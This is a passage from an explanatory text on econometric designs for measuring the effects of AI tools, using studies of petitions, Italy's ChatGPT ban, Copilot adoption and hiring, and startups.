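The comparison in the first row is the valuable one because it identifies the effect of the offer on researchers at the institutions in that wave without any assumption about trends. In the third row, researchers in the early half may still be using methods and code from their year with the model, so the comparison would understate the effect of current access. A difference between the January and May waves would be hard to interpret because the institutions differ and OpenAI will probably have released a better model in between.

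Suppose that each wave covers 600 institutions with 50 recipients each, and that a researcher posts an average of 1.5 papers in six months, with a standard deviation of 2 (all invented figures). A correlation of 0.02 between researchers at the same institution would roughly double the variance of the estimate, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.064 papers, or 4% of the average. But many scientists already pay for a chatbot. If the offer raises the use of advanced models by only 40 percentage points, the interval for the effect on those additional users widens to about 11%. Six months may also be too short for papers in some fields, so it would be wise to record earlier steps such as code, data sets and grant applications.

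Anticipation could inflate the estimated effect. A biologist who learns in January that free access arrives in July may save a tedious analysis for July, which lowers the late half's output before then. To limit this, OpenAI could tell each institution its date only a few weeks ahead. Making some institutions wait raises a milder ethical question than usual, because the company is phasing in the programme anyway.

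None of this would show what a full year of access does, because the late half stops being a control group after six months. If more qualified researchers apply than there are places, OpenAI could also choose the recipients by lottery and use the remaining qualified applicants as a holdout.

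## Releasing by region or by tier

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to half of a city's accountants by lottery, and firms in the city respond by hiring fewer accountants. Both halves face the same weaker job market, so comparing them shows how much faster the winners work but not the fall in hiring. If the company instead releases the assistant in some cities and holds it back in others, it can compare total hiring between them, including the hiring of people who never use the assistant.

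That comparison needs many regions, boundaries that people can't easily cross, and a release order unrelated to local trends. As with offices and teams, launching first where sales are growing fastest biases the comparison, though launching first in the largest markets doesn't by itself. Governments also influence the order. ChatGPT was unavailable in China, Iran and Russia in 2024, and those countries differ from the rest in many ways besides access to chatbots. In an interview published by GitHub (2024), a researcher on a cross-country study of ChatGPT calls it observational because access wasn't random.

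City limits make poor boundaries for a regional release because people commute across them, so researchers often use commuting zones, areas in which most residents also work. National borders separate job markets better, but they are no better at containing the use of software.

### Eleven weeks on Change.org

In 2023 Change.org, a petition website, added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, and Australia got it in late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and used the eleven-week gap for a difference-in-differences analysis. Two Change.org employees told them that Australia's delay was due to internal logistics. This makes the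 delay useful to researchers, because its cause has little to do with how Australian petitions were doing.

With access to the tool, the median petition grew by 54 words from a base of 110, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%. The word "implement" appeared in under 1% of petition titles before the tool and in 4–5% afterwards. Its use took off in October in the first three countries and around December in Australia, a difference in timing that is hard to explain except by the tool.

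Petitions didn't attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 35%, a change that could be due to chance. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 points from a base of 39%. But student raters scored a sample of petitions from after the launch higher on writing and persuasiveness than a sample from before it. Corpus and colleagues suggest that readers may distrust text that looks AI-written, or that people promote a petition less when they didn't write it themselves, but they can't test either idea with their data.

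These are effects of access to the built-in tool, and Australians could still use ChatGPT. In the last full week before Australia got access, the researchers' classifier flagged 68% of petitions in the launch countries as AI-written and 28% in Australia. Some of the 28% are false alarms, since the classifier also flagged about 9% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The study has two larger weaknesses. From April to September 2023, Change.org ran an A/B test in the launch countries, showing the tool to only some users. Corpus and colleagues don't know who saw it, or what share of users did, so they had to drop 26 weeks of data. Their baseline therefore ends six months before the full launch, and they count any change in the gap between the countries during those months as an effect of the tool. If Change.org assigned users at random, as companies usually do in such tests,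 its records contain a better experiment than the researchers' comparison of countries. The discarded weeks include 82,504 petitions, about twice as many as the eleven weeks they could use.

The other weakness is that Australia was the only control country in the main analysis, and it held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison. If the campaign drew signatures to Australian petitions, the tool would look harmful in the other three countries. Corpus and colleagues ran the same analysis on the previous year's dates and found no effect. This is evidence against ordinary seasonal differences, but it can't rule out the effect of a one-off event like the referendum.

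### What a handful of regions can show

Everyone in a region shares its elections, strikes and holidays. Let $\sigma_R^2$ be the variance of these local shocks to a region's average change, and $\sigma_U^2$ the variance of individual changes around that average. For regions of equal size, the variance of a DiD estimate is

$$\sigma_R^2\left(\frac{1}{R_1} + \frac{1}{R_0}\right) + \sigma_U^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right),$$

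where $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the numbers of regions with and without access, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of people in them. More users shrink only the second term. If local shocks have a standard deviation of 2%, a comparison of one region with another has a 95% interval of about ±5.5%, even with a million users in each. With ten regions on each side, the interval is about ±1.8%.

Standard errors that ignore local shocks will be too small. The main analysis of the Change.org data allows for shocks that all countries share in a given month. An alternative analysis allows for shocks within each country, but it has only four countries to estimate them from.

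| Effect of access | Estimate | 95% interval, clustered by month | 95% interval, clustered by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median words | +54 | 47 to 60 | 39 to 68 |
| Reading level (school grades) | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Petitions with a comment (points) | −2.5 | −6.4 to 1.3 | −8.3 to 3.3 |
| Petitions with ten signatures (points) | −5.3 | Excludes zero (p = 0.001) | −11.6 to 0.9 |

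The effects on the text hold either way, but the fall in signatures is no longer statistically significant when the errors are clustered by country. It would be a mistake to treat the last column as correct, though, because its interval for reading level is narrower. That makes little sense if countries have shocks of their own, and it suggests that four countries are too few to estimate the error reliably. The safest reading is that the tool changed the writing and that there is no sign it helped petitions succeed.

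Drawing lots for the order of release lets a company test for an effect without estimating the shocks, as with the six teams in the previous section. But with four countries, one of which waits, there are only four possible draws, so even the most extreme result has a one in four chance of arising by luck. Six regions split evenly give 20 possible draws, and eight give 70. A company with fewer than six regions can't reach the usual 5% threshold this way, however large the effect.

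### Building a comparison region out of several

If no single region resembles the one that got access, a weighted average of several may. This is the idea behind synthetic control. The researcher chooses a weight $w_j$ for each region $j$ without access, with no negative weights and a total of 1, to minimize the gap before access:

$$\sum_{t<g}\Big(Y_{1,t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}\Big)^2$$

Here $Y_{1,t}$ is the outcome in the region that gets access in period $g$. The estimated effect in each later period is the remaining gap between that region and its weighted average. In this invented example, access starts in month 4:

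| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch region | 40 | 44 | 46 | 52 |
| Region A | 30 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| Region B | 50 | 52 | 52 | 54 |
| Half A, half B | 40 | 44 | 46 | 49 |

Neither region A nor region B moved in parallel with the launch region, but their average matched it exactly for three months. The estimated effect is 52 − 49 = 3. Difference-in-differences with a month 3 baseline would give 2 with region A as the control and 4 with region B.

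To judge whether a gap of 3 is large, the researcher repeats the exercise for each region without access, as if it had launched. If the real launch region has the biggest gap out of 20, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 20. With only a few regions, this test is as weak as the lottery. The weights can also fit noise if there are only a few months of data before access, as in the table.

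Corpus and colleagues used synthetic control to add New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late but had failed their check for parallel trends. The estimates were similar in direction and size. That makes a purely Australian explanation less likely, but three comparison countries are very few.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later. The ban was a staggered rollout in reverse, since one country lost access while its neighbours kept it. The regulator's reasons had nothing to do with programmers' output, so the ban's timing is well suited to measuring how losing ChatGPT affected them. Even so, studies of the ban disagree about its effect on programmers.

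*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has more data and different measures. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for much longer.

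| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,000 | 36,000 | 88,000 |
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Days around the ban | Four days before, four during | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Overall effect of the ban | Software releases down about 50% for two working days | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
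| Less experienced developers | Mixed | About 8% more likely to produce something on a given day | Output down 15.2% |

The 50% fall was from a low base. About 2.4% of developers with an employer or other organization on their profile published a release on a given day, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The paper's broader measures of output didn't change significantly.

The other two studies contradict each other on novices, perhaps partly because they measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main 2024 measure is whether a developer did anything productive that day. A novice who falls from five code changes a day to two would look unchanged on that measure, but would show a large drop in Bonabi and colleagues' weekly totals. The studies also define "less experienced" differently, as about half the developers in the first and the newest quarter in the second.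 Kreitmeir and Raschky's study covers only four days, a very short time to judge software work, so the longer study is the better guide to the effect of losing access for a month.

Both studies understate the uncertainty, though, because they calculate standard errors as if the only noise came from individual developers, when just one country lost access. Bonabi and colleagues' interval is a fall of about 2% to 10%. If each country also had its own shocks, with a standard deviation of 2%, comparing one country with a ban to two without would widen the interval to a fall of about 0 to 12%.

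Many Italians also evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. They found that Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points out of 100 on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%.

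If a third of Italian ChatGPT users got around the block and lost nothing, the ban's effect would be two-thirds of the effect of losing access. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore call their 2024 estimates a lower bound. But their first paper suggested that developers lost output because they spent time looking for ways around the ban, which would make the ban look more harmful than losing the chatbot is. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by studying only the first week, when they expected little VPN use, and got similar results. However, search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which doesn't support that expectation.

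del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that natural experiments generally show smaller productivity gains from AI than field experiments do. They attribute this to the difficulty of integrating AI into real work, but leaky boundaries may also explain part of the gap, because measured gains shrink when the control group can use AI anyway.

### Paid plans, waitlists and vetted partners

Within a region, companies also release by tier. The newest model may go to subscribers on the expensive plan, to people at the front of a waitlist, or to partners that the company has vetted. Differences in outcomes between these groups and everyone else usually reflect who is in the groups more than the effect of the product.

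People who upgrade to a premium plan often have a reason for the timing, like a developer who installs a coding assistant when moving to a new project. Waitlists favour people who follow AI news and already have a use in mind. Vetting favours organizations with skilled staff. A company can keep all three tiers and still get a valid comparison if some part of the access decision doesn't depend on the applicant.

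The simplest way is a lottery among applicants, which would also suit OpenAI's programme for academics. A lottery measures the effect of the offer only on firms keen enough to apply, which may be larger than the effect on a typical firm.

The odds don't have to be equal, but the analysis has to account for them. Suppose 100 hospitals and 100 shops apply, and the company draws 80 of the hospitals and 20 of the shops. The product has no effect, but hospitals were going to grow by 10% and shops not at all. The winners then grow by 8% on average and the losers by 2%, so the product appears to add 6 percentage points. Comparing winning hospitals with losing hospitals, and winning shops with losing shops, gives the correct answer of zero.

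A company that insists on choosing partners by merit can score the applications and admit everyone above a fixed cut-off. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 70, and a firm's growth without the product rises by 0.2 points for each point of its score. Admitted firms average a score of 85 and rejected firms 35, so the admitted firms grow by 10 points more even if the product is useless. But a firm that scored 70 is much like one that scored 69. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it estimates

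$$\tau_{70} = \lim_{s \downarrow 70} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow 70} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s],$$

the jump in the average outcome $Y$ as the score $S$ crosses 70. In practice, researchers fit a line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

The design fails if applicants or reviewers nudge scores over the cut-off. The usual warning sign is a pile-up of firms just above it, at 70 and 71. The design also uses little of the data. For example, only 100 of 1,000 applicants may score within five points of the cut-off. And it measures the effect on firms that barely qualified, when the company may care most about those that scored 95. If reviewers can't tell a 68 from a 72, they could admit the clear cases and draw lots for the rest, which gives a wider comparison group.

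Researchers can also compare people just before and just after a waitlist cutoff. If a company admits the first 10,000 people on its waitlist in March and the next 10,000 in June, numbers 9,900 and 10,100 may have signed up minutes apart, but only number 9,900 has access for those three months. Comparing the whole first batch with the whole second batch is worse, because the keenest people signed up first. Waitlist order should also depend only on when people signed up. Many companies let people move up by inviting friends, which makes a person's position depend partly on having friends who like new software. Drawing lots among everyone who signed up on the same day avoids this problem.

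### A line that Anthropic couldn't enforce

All these designs assume that the company can keep excluded people out. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it three days later to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

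Nationality is a sharp boundary on paper, since an American engineer would keep the model while a Canadian at the next desk would lose it. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

Checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could also cover indirect use through internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that send requests to the models. For example, a company's code-review software may send work from employees of several nationalities through one account.

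Restoring access by organization was feasible. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organizations while Anthropic worked with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. A developer that wants a comparison to hold should therefore assign access by something it already checks, such as the account or organization, rather than by a personal trait it would have to start verifying.

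The suspension itself provides little evidence of how the models affect their users. Everyone lost Fable 5 at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, and few could have reorganized their work around a product that was three days old.

The return of Mythos 5 created a comparison between organizations that had it back and partners still waiting. But the government chose the first group, and American companies and agencies may well have been following a different trend from foreign partners. Anthropic could have asked to restore access to the remaining partners in a random order once the government had cleared them. Comparing their records of vulnerabilities found and fixed would then have shown what the model adds to cyber defence, though some defenders would have gone without it for a few more weeks.

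## Encouraging some firms to adopt earlier

Once a product is on general sale, a company can rarely withhold it from some firms for research, but it can still run a randomized encouragement, in which it offers a random group of firms a discount, a training course, a free trial or a sales call. More of those firms then adopt, or they adopt sooner. Researchers compare the whole encouraged group, including firms that ignored the offer and firms that would have bought the product anyway, with all the other firms. Comparing only the firms that responded would again mean comparing keen firms with reluctant ones.

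### From the effect of a push to the effect of a product

Suppose a vendor offers a free training course for its AI tool to a random half of 2,000 firms. A year later, 50% of the firms with the offer use the tool, compared with 30% of the rest. Economists sort the firms into groups by how they respond:

- Always-takers adopt with or without the offer. They are 30% of firms, the share that adopted without it.
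- Never-takers don't adopt either way. They are 50% of firms, the share that turned the tool down despite the offer.
- Compliers adopt only if they get the offer. They are the remaining 20%.

Random assignment makes these shares the same in both halves, apart from chance differences. Nobody can identify every firm's type, though, because a firm that got the offer and adopted could be either an always-taker or a complier.

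Suppose firms with the offer hire 19 people per quarter on average, and the rest hire 20. The offer changed adoption at one firm in five. If it affects hiring only through adoption, those firms, the compliers, account for the whole difference, so adoption reduced their hiring by an average of 5 people per quarter.

To write this in general, let $Z_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ gets the encouragement and 0 otherwise. Let $D_i(z)$ be 1 if the firm would adopt when $Z_i = z$, and let $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ now stand for its outcome with and without adoption. Then

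$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0] = \mathbb{E}\big[(D_i(1) - D_i(0))\,(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0))\big].$$

The first factor on the right is 1 for compliers and 0 for always-takers and never-takers, so the right-hand side is the share of compliers times the average effect on them. The same subtraction for adoption instead of hiring gives the share of compliers alone. Dividing one by the other leaves the complier effect:

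$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[D \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid Z=0]} = \frac{19 - 20}{0.5 - 0.3} = -5$$

The numerator is the intention-to-treat effect, and economists call the denominator the first stage. Ni and colleagues used the same division at Alibaba to convert the effect of access into the effect of use. Workers in their control group couldn't open the assistant, so there were no always-takers.

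### When the division goes wrong

The encouragement has to change adoption, a condition called relevance. If a discount raises adoption by only 2 percentage points, the ratio divides a noisy number by another that is close to zero, and small chance differences in the data can produce very large estimates. Researchers usually check relevance with the first-stage F-statistic. In simple cases, this is the encouragement's estimated effect on adoption divided by its standard error, then squared. Researchers used to accept values above about 10, but stricter modern thresholds are above 20.

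The encouragement must also affect outcomes only through adoption, a condition called exclusion. Training courses often violate it. Suppose the tool is useless, but the vendor's course includes a day on planning software projects, which raises output by 1% at every firm that gets the offer, whether or not it buys the tool. With a first stage of 20 points, the ratio gives an estimated gain of 5% from the tool, because any direct effect of the encouragement is multiplied by five. The Alibaba study could have a milder form of this problem, since a worker who reads the AI's suggestion and then types a similar reply may benefit from it without counting as a user.

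Finally, the encouragement must not deter any firm that would otherwise have adopted, a condition called monotonicity. A sales call might alert a firm's security team, which then blocks a purchase that a manager was about to make. Suppose the calls persuade 25% of firms to adopt and deter another 5%, so that adoption rises by 20 percentage points. Adopting adds 2 units of output at the persuaded firms and 12 at the deterred firms, which were keen to adopt because they had more to gain. The calls then change average output by 0.25 × 2 − 0.05 × 12 = −0.1. Dividing this by the 0.2 rise in adoption gives an estimated effect of −0.5, even though the tool helps every firm that uses it.

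Randomizing the encouragement does not guarantee relevance, exclusion or monotonicity. Researchers can check relevance in the adoption data, but for exclusion and monotonicity they must mostly rely on arguments about how the encouragement works.

### A study assistant in Chile

For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a ChatGPT-based assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and trained it on ten semesters of course materials. University rules didn't allow him to restrict access, so he randomized encouragement to use it. A third of the students got three emails in the three days before the midterm, with a link, an example question and a short video. The analysis covers 303 students.

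The emails raised the share of students who said they had used the assistant by 11 points, from 51% to 62%, an increase significant only at the 10% level, with a first-stage F-statistic of only about 3.4. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gallegos concludes that encouraging adoption wasn't enough to improve learning. But the estimated effect of using the assistant is 0.48 standard deviations with a standard error of 1.04, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to +2.5, which includes both no effect and a very large benefit.

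Students reported their own use, and emails that repeat the assistant's name may lead them to remember using it, or to say that they did. If so, the true rise in use is smaller than 11 points, and the effect of use is larger than the ratio implies. Nearly all the students used some AI tool (95% of the control group in the survey at the final exam), so the experiment measures what this assistant adds to ordinary chatbots.

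Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the class again. This time about half the students got emails with prompts that asked the assistant to act as a tutor, for example by withholding the answer and guiding them step by step. Reported use again rose by 11 points, but grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and the share of students who passed the exam rose by 13 points from 65%.

Dividing 0.22 by 0.11 would mean that using the assistant raises a student's grade by two standard deviations, which isn't believable. The emails almost certainly also taught students who would have used the assistant anyway to use it better, which violates exclusion if adoption is the treatment. Gallegos avoids the problem by treating exposure to the guidance as the treatment. Exposure rose by 58 points, and he estimates that it raised grades by 0.39 standard deviations.

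The contrast between the two sets of emails is suggestive, but the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 could be due to chance. The exams also differed, since the final counts for more and students need to pass the course to enter the master's stage.

### What a weak push costs

As in the randomized Copilot rollouts, the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in adoption between the groups. If encouragement raises adoption by 20 percentage points, the study needs $1/0.2^2 = 25$ times as many firms as a trial in which every firm offered the tool adopts it and no other firm does.

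Suppose firms' quarterly hiring has a standard deviation of 60% after adjusting for its past level, and the tool cuts hiring by 10%. The full-compliance trial needs about 1,100 firms for an 80% chance of detecting the cut at the usual 5% level. The encouragement study needs about 28,000, because the difference between its groups is only 2%. If stronger encouragement raised adoption by 40 points, about 7,100 firms would be enough.

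A company that is short of customers should therefore spend more on each encouragement before it tries to recruit more firms. But stronger encouragements are more likely to affect firms directly. A large discount saves money for always-takers, which would have paid full price, and they may spend the savings on staff. In the earlier example, if each always-taker hires one extra person as a result, the gap between the groups shrinks from −1 to −0.7 and the estimated effect of the tool from −5 to −3.5. Making a sales call six months earlier costs little and gives the firm no money, so the exclusion assumption is easier to defend.

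### Contract reviews at 5,414 firms

The most informative study of this kind uses GitHub's launch of the enterprise version of Copilot in January 2023 as a nonrandomized push toward adoption. In a paper published in November 2026, Raymond and Dillon studied hiring at 5,414 large firms that were already GitHub customers. These firms average about 8,300 employees and together employ about 38% of the US programming workforce.

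Developers at such firms usually can't install new software on their own, because lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve it. A scheduled contract review with GitHub, typically once a year, already brings these people together, so buying Copilot then is easier than starting a separate purchase. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms that increased their ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review. Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records as of December 2022, a month before the launch, so firms are unlikely to have chosen the date with Copilot in mind.

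They used the imputation estimator to estimate effects on both adoption and hiring, with firms still waiting for their review as the controls. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives the complier effect. Economists call this method instrumented difference-in-differences. Because the review dates were not randomly assigned, it requires parallel trends in both adoption and hiring, as well as relevance, exclusion and monotonicity.

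The outcome is the log of quarterly hires into technical jobs, such as software, data and security engineering.

| Quarters after review | Effect on log hires | Effect on adoption | Ratio | Change in hires among compliers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | +5.7 points | −0.365 | −31% | −74% to +42% |
| 2 | −0.050 | +10.7 points | −0.467 | −37% | −70% to +9% |
| 3 | −0.063 | +16.1 points | −0.391 | −32% | −64% to +5% |
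| 4 | −0.073 | +21.5 points | −0.340 | −29% | −61% to +9% |

The 29% in the last row is the paper's headline result. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, so a 29% fall would leave about 39. But the interval includes zero, as it does in every row. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring at all is somewhat stronger. In monthly data, technical hiring was 7.6% lower a year after the review, which is significant at the 5% level, though the quarterly estimate of −0.073 is not. The first stage is strong, with an F-statistic of 30.7. So the data favour a substantial fall in hiring among compliers, but its size is very uncertain.

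Firms didn't lay off more people, and total technical headcount hardly changed. The average firm has 823 technical workers, and a 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of that headcount. A study that tracks only employment, like most of the research on AI and jobs, could easily miss a change of this size in its first year.

The ratio counts firms as adopters or non-adopters at each date, which is valid only if the effect doesn't depend on how long a firm has had Copilot. That assumption is hard to accept. Suppose a firm would have bought Copilot in month 10 but buys it in month 0 because of its review. At month 12 it counts as an always-taker, since it would have had Copilot by then anyway, but it has had the tool for twelve months instead of two. If Copilot reduces hiring more as firms get used to it, the review lowers this firm's hiring without changing whether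 it counts as an adopter, so the ratio overstates the complier effect. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that their design can't separate an immediate effect from one that grows.

Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which supplied the licence and contract data. A Microsoft Research fellowship supported Raymond, who is at MIT. A finding that a product reduces junior hiring isn't obviously good publicity, although it may appeal to firms that want to cut costs. The larger drawback is that outsiders probably can't rerun the analysis without GitHub's records.

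### Opposite answers from the same firms

Raymond and Dillon also ran the comparisons that researchers would have made without the review dates, and got contradictory results. They first compared each firm before and after it adopted Copilot, using TWFE. Technical hiring was about 5% lower after adoption, but technical headcount was about 2% higher. They then compared eventual adopters with firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Adopters' hiring fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, while their headcount rose by about 7%.

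A researcher with hiring data would therefore conclude that AI reduces employment, while one with headcount data would conclude that it increases employment. The eventual adopters' hiring boom in 2021 explains much of this difference. Their later hiring looks weak compared with the boom, but their headcount looks strong because most of the people hired during it were still there. Neither comparison isolates Copilot's effect.

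### Could something else have happened at the reviews?

If firms also reset their budgets around the time of the contract review, hiring could fall afterwards even if Copilot had no effect. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each review had taken place a year earlier, before the enterprise version existed. Those reviews couldn't change Copilot adoption, so any effect on hiring would have to come through something else, which would violate exclusion. They found no significant effect, but the test covers only two quarters after the pretend reviews, and the real fall in hiring came mostly in the third and fourth. In the second quarter, the placebo estimate was −0.033, about two-thirds of the real estimate of −0.050, and neither is significant. The test makes a sharp budget cut at the review unlikely, but it can't rule out one that takes most of a year to affect hiring.

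Hiring of accountants is better evidence. Almost every firm in the sample employs accountants, and general hiring freezes and office chatbots would affect their hiring too, but Copilot wouldn't. Firms didn't hire fewer accountants after reviews.

Firm size is the main imbalance. Firms with annual reviews in the first half of 2023 were larger than firms with later reviews, by 0.24 standard deviations of log headcount. GitHub's sales staff earn commissions that rise with contract value, so they used to sign up the biggest customers early in the year, and those customers' annual reviews stayed in those months. Early and late firms were similar on the other characteristics that Raymond and Dillon checked, such as hiring rates and the share of software engineers, whereas adopters and non-adopters differed on almost all of them.

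The size gap would bias the estimates if large firms cut hiring faster in 2023 than smaller ones. When Raymond and Dillon allowed small, medium and large firms to follow separate trends, the estimated effect of a review on technical hiring went from −0.073 to −0.077, so size probably doesn't explain the result.

Firms could also have brought purchases forward, or put them off, because a review was coming. Delays would threaten monotonicity, since a firm that would have bought Copilot in March might wait for its June review. Among firms that hadn't yet adopted, about 4% adopted in each month before the review, with no rise or dip as it approached, and the rate jumped in the review month. The steady rate before the review suggests that few firms did either.

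### Fewer junior coding jobs

Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before the launch and score how much of each job was coding. Software engineering scored highest, at 47%, and design engineering lowest, at 5%. Hiring fell in junior jobs with a lot of coding, and neither coding content nor seniority alone predicted where it fell. The estimated effect of a review on junior hiring was negative in all four roles with the most coding and positive in the other four. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern.

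For junior software engineers, reviews lowered log quarterly hires by 0.108 and raised adoption by 21.1 percentage points, which implies that hiring fell by about 40% among compliers. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%. The estimate for experienced engineers is much smaller and not significant. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-intensive roles, and the estimates imply that adoption reduces this share to 52%.

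The difference between juniors in coding-heavy roles and everyone else is statistically stronger than the overall fall in hiring. It is also harder to explain by a general technology slump, because a firm-wide hiring freeze would normally affect junior security engineers as well as junior programmers.

The number of experienced hires did not change, but those who joined as software engineers in the third and fourth quarters after a review had about 1.3 more years of experience since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Coding tools seem to have reduced these firms' demand for beginners, whereas evidence from customer support, where the newest workers gained most from AI, might suggest that demand would rise. The data end in June 2025 and mostly describe tools that complete code and answer questions, not today's agents.

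### Case studies for 515 startups

Researchers have also randomized encouragement among whole firms. In *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), 515 startups took part in an online programme for founders. All of them got AI credits, access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general business practice.

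The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the control group. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They said they needed 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour didn't change.

The revenue result deserves more caution than the rest. The gains were largest at or above the 90th percentile, about 26 firms in a group of 258, so a typical startup may have gained little. The researchers' registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes are the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months. The researchers planned to measure demand for labour by the kinds of skills founders expect to advertise for, so the experiment provides little evidence about actual hiring.

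All the startups had AI, so this encouragement changed how widely they used it, not whether they adopted it. Dividing the revenue gain by the number of extra uses would not give a reliable value per use, because a founder who reads how a successful company organizes its teams may also pick up ideas about pricing or customers that would raise revenue without any AI. The workshops for the control group balance the time and attention each group received, but not this content. The experiment does measure the effect of the case studies themselves well, which is useful to anyone who runs a training programme.

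### Which firms the answer describes

A complier effect describes only the firms that adopted because of the encouragement. In Raymond and Dillon's study, these firms would buy Copilot at a scheduled meeting but wouldn't yet arrange a separate purchase. They make up about a fifth of the sample a year after the review, and nearly all are large, established companies. Always-takers, which bought Copilot without waiting for a review, may respond differently. They may have reorganized more around the tool, or grown because of it and hired more.

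The difference matters when estimating how much of the slump in technical hiring AI caused. Between 2022 and 2024, quarterly technical hiring at these firms fell by 29%, from 55.3 per firm to 39.2. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot explains 19% of the fall if it affected only compliers, and 51% if it affected all adopters as much as it affected compliers. The design can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and neither accounts for programmers who found jobs at other firms.

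For some decisions, compliers are the right firms to study. A government considering a subsidy for AI training wants to know what happens at firms that would adopt because of the subsidy, and the firms that respond to a randomized training offer are a good guide. A government that wants to forecast entry-level hiring also needs to know about always-takers, since they adopt first and employ more people. Small firms matter for both purposes, but the Copilot study has few of them.

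Researchers can estimate what share of compliers have a given characteristic, even though they can't identify each complier. That share equals the share of all firms with the characteristic, multiplied by the ratio of the first stage among those firms to the overall first stage. Suppose half of a vendor's customers are small firms, and a discount raises adoption by 30 percentage points among small firms and by 10 among large ones. The overall first stage is then 20 points, so 0.5 × 30/20 = 75% of the compliers are small.

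Different kinds of encouragement also lead different firms to adopt. A discount mostly works on firms that are short of money, training on those that lack skills, and a sales call on those that hadn't got round to it. A vendor with enough customers could randomize all three and compare the complier effects, which are the effects on firms that adopted because of the encouragement. If the three estimates were similar, it would be more reasonable to apply them to firms that none of the three had led to adopt.

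## Spillovers and market-wide effects

A firm that hires fewer junior programmers leaves more of them for its competitors, so the waiting firms in Raymond and Dillon's study may have hired some of the people the reviewed firms turned away. Better randomization wouldn't fix this, because a lottery makes the two groups of firms alike at the start, but firms that share customers or recruit from the same pool usually still affect each other afterwards.

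### Ten customers each

Suppose 200 firms share a market and have 100 customers each. A lottery gives half of them an AI marketing tool, and every firm that gets the tool uses it. Each of these firms wins ten customers, all from firms without the tool. Firms with the tool now have 110 customers, and firms without it have 90 on average. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated gain of 20 customers per firm, even though the market still has 20,000 customers in total.

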